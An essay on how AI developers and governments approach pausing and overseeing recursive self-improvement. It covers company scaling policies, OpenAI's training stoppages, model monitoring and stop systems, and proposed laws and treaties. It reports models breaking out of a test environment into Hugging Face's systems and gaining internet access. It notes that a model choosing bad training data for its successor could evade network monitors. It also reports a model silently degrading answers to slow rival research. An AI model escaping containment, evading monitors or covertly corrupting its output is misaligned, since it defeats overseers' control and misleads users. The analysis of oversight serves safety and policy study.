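The first rules that could make an AI developer wait were ones that AI companies wrote for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model was about to reach one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features these frameworks share.

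### Where companies draw the line

A rule of this kind works only if people can tell when a model has crossed the line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has one for automated research:

| Level | What reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls |
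| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | OpenAI halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further | Logging of all critical development work, security research, alignment tests and a risk report with outside review |

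OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence but could be reached very late. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. That is close enough to Anthropic's threshold that people dispute whether the company has crossed it, but far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure of a fivefold speedup, it would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. A superhuman research agent might be an earlier sign, but there is no agreed test for one.

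Anthropic has rewritten its definition three times in 2026. In February it replaced two older levels with a single level, defined as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April it chose the first meaning. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually bring a much smaller gain.

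The July version also requires progress to be faster than before, not just faster than it would be without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools double it again. The pace is unchanged, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though half the progress depends on AI. The company's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The requirement makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, but it is little help in judging whether people still control the research, because they could have lost track of it at any speed.

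Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes the danger as misuse, in which someone might use a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. Guarding the model against theft is a natural response to misuse, but it does less to prevent a company's own agents from building its next model with too little supervision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The February rewrite also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own. One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had expected the thresholds to be clear, but as models approached them, nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed. In biology, for example, Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was no more useful, because more powerful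 models were available by the time it finished.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic argues in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could force it to stop. They considered the collective problem real and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause for cases where a competitor reached the same level without equivalent safeguards. They came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it might not keep.

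They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading company took the danger seriously, whereas a report that rates the risk as too high and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. Other companies may also treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Although the new policy requires regular risk reports, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

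Anthropic's old policy included a specific protection against the risks of automated research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of this kind, at a higher threshold, but it no longer promises to make one itself regardless of what others do.

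Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic may rarely have the evidence that either promise requires, because several leading companies have similar capabilities and keep their best models private. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

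### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026 because of its models' hacking abilities rather than how fast they were improving. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Other OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

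In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. Smaller runs continued under stricter rules.

Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Now detectors check the internal activity of its stronger models at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.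 This is one of the few published figures for the cost of keeping control, and it suggests that a company can do a good deal of monitoring without losing most of its speed.

The new rules did not prevent a second stoppage. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

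OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

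These measures apply inside the company, where any self-improvement would happen first, and they make it much easier to stop a model that tries to escape. They would do less about a model that stayed on its own machines and chose bad training data for its successor, since that would not set off a network alarm. Research also continued after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, with its researchers moving most of the freed chips to other models.

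### Limits on what the models will do

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, which is the right instruction for a research agent that could raise its score by cheating. But as of September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is not due to guide development until 2027. The code's value will depend on whether the trained behaviour carries over to new situations, which so far it does only unevenly.

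Anthropic has tried to stop its models from speeding up other developers. In June 2026 it began limiting how well Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier language-model development, such as building the software for pre-training. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that recent models can accelerate their own development. Users don't see when the limits apply. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but Willison objects to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research. The limits do little about self-improvement at Anthropic itself. They also make independent checks harder, and they kept Fable 5 out of the shadow evaluations.

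### A pause that others can check

If stopping alone mostly changes who is in front, the companies might stop together. The economics blog Noahpinion calls deliberately slowing AI development "pacing", and describes the biggest question in that debate as whether to curb AI's role in designing better AI. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint stop would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

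Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A toy version with invented numbers shows what verification could achieve. Suppose that leading is worth 100 to a company, drawing level is worth 50 and falling behind is worth nothing. If both companies wait, there is no catastrophe. If either starts, there is a 10% chance of one, which wipes out any gains and costs each company a further 100 or 1,000. The expected results for one company are:

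| Cost of a catastrophe | Its choice | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wait | 50 | −10 |
| 100 | Start | 80 | 35 |
| 1,000 | Wait | 50 | −100 |
| 1,000 | Start | −10 | −55 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, each company does better by starting self-improvement whatever its rival does. Both therefore start and get 35, although both would have got 50 by waiting. Seeing that the rival had stopped would only confirm that a company could take the lead, so somebody would have to penalize starting. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, a company does better to wait as long as it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that its rival is waiting too, and otherwise does better to start. Inspections could give it the confidence to wait. Anthropic's conditional offer makes sense for a company facing the larger loss, but a company facing the smaller one would have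 a reason to break the agreement.

Inspections would be difficult. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Arms-control treaties such as the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles show that rivals can verify each other's promises, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect because it needs no new chips. Inspectors could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to run experiments on a successor model.

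They would therefore need records of what the chips were doing. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool announced in November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. A company could open such a system to inspectors, but they would still have to confirm that it covered all the company's computers, including rented ones.

A pause also needs an agreed start, an agreed end and someone to settle disputes, and Anthropic has not proposed any of these in detail. OpenAI has since suggested part of an answer, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left the exact threshold open but suggested measuring progress partly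 by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Companies could compare perplexity fairly easily, but it would miss much of the improvement from post-training and better agent software, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

Ending a pause when safeguards pass a test is more sensible than ending it on a fixed date, because time alone doesn't make a model safer. But the pause might last indefinitely if nobody could devise a convincing test, and companies would then have a growing incentive to accept a weak one.

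### Is less oversight the plan?

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks talk of safeguards obscures what the companies are trying to do. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that they intend to hand over AI research to more AI systems than people could watch. Staff would read AI-written reports about the next generation of models, but the reports would arrive faster than anyone could read them. She believes most of the public doesn't know about this plan and would try to stop it if they did.

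The companies' statements support much of Piper's description. OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, and Anthropic expects people's role in fully recursive development to shrink to oversight and verification. The companies would dispute the word "losing", because they also plan to use AI to monitor AI. Whether that amounts to control depends on whether the monitors catch what people miss, and whether people could tell if the monitors stopped doing so. Piper is right that the plan reduces human attention per unit of research. But people's ability to stop the systems need not shrink equally, and OpenAI's stop orders are a small counterexample.

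The usual reply to critics like Piper is that a company that paused alone would lose its lead to less careful rivals. This is a reasonable objection to long pauses, since a company three months ahead can keep most of its lead if it stops for two weeks, as OpenAI may have done, but not if it stops for six months. However, Piper wants governments to regulate the companies, and a rule that slowed all of them would not give the lead to any rival in the same country. The objection would then apply only to foreign competitors, whom a national law can't reach.

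### What the law reaches

American states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

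Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the audits will begin after the change they would most need to examine.

The laws grew partly out of the companies' own frameworks and share some of their weaknesses. A company must say how it manages catastrophic risk, but it has considerable freedom to set its own thresholds. Chan and colleagues add that the reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what to report about it. A developer could follow the rules without the government knowing how much of the developer's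 research AI was doing.

### Banning something hard to define

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects in its headline that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

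The narrower ban is easier to defend but may be no easier to draft. AlphaEvolve used Gemini to shorten Gemini's training by 1%, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. A ban on AI that contributes to better AI would cover both uses, along with ordinary programming tools. If the ban applied only to AI that builds its successor with no human help, it might cover nothing, since a company could keep one person to approve each step without understanding it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is, and a court would have to decide that if one company's model improved another's.

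The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, started a project on recursive self-improvement (RSI) with a grant of $875,000. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take. When it launched the project, the institute also said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

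One way round the problem is to regulate how a company arranges the work. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for setting thresholds by what models can do without breaking down the feedback loop itself. It proposes five tiers:

| What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
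| Improves a system towards a fixed goal | Isolated machines and stored logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restricted resources and outside tests |
| Carries out most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and international review of every experiment |

The commentary would also bar a system that proposes a change from evaluating it, and require people to approve every major change before deployment. The tiers are more practical than a single definition of RSI because routine work can continue while the requirements rise. AlphaEvolve would probably fall in the second tier. But regulators would still need to measure when AI does "most" of the research, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI give very different impressions depending on whether they count code, hours or supervision.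 Separate evaluators would also help less if they were copies of the same model.

### Governments pull in different directions

A national ban can't stop development elsewhere, and Britain wants an international agreement. In a November 2026 speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

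The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover most frontier developers. The proposal is closer to a set of principles than to the verifiable pause Anthropic describes. A country could endorse human oversight without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Shared incident reports might still be a useful start, because governments would learn about the same failures.

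The US government's position makes stronger measures difficult. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That leaves some room for an agreement that also binds China. But most of the leading companies are American, so a pause without the US government's support would depend on the companies' consent.

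### Seeing, slowing and preparing

Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain more information first, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects, rather than choose a ban or a pause now. An intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so they argue that governments have to build these powers in advance and use them as evidence comes in.

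Companies could report standard figures on how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide their research spending. They could also explain how they decide to give research agents wider access. Outside evaluators could test models before a company uses them internally, and some might work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. These measures would answer much of the criticism of the state laws, and disclosure would depend less on what a company chooses to redact.

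To constrain an intelligence explosion, governments could require adequate monitoring before a company expands automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A limit would address the speed of self-improvement directly, unlike most other policies, but companies would have to accept how capability is measured. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with METR's assumptions that a company could dispute almost any finding that it had exceeded a limit. Governments could more easily require isolated networks for risky tests, or arrange with data-centre operators how to pause particular research jobs.

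Preparation includes emergency plans for a loss of control, better defences against engineered diseases, and ways to use AI safely in government so that officials can respond faster. Chan and colleagues also suggest simulated crises and international agreements to share incident reports. These measures would be useful even if AI progress slowed, which makes them easier to justify before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

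Powers to constrain research carry the greatest risk of abuse. An official who can halt a dangerous job at a data centre can also halt the work of a company that has displeased the government, and detailed reports on research methods would be valuable to a favoured competitor. Governments could reduce this risk by applying the same published thresholds to every developer and letting courts review each order to stop. But a court may take weeks to review an order, and in a fast enough intelligence explosion the order would have to take effect before any judge had seen the evidence.
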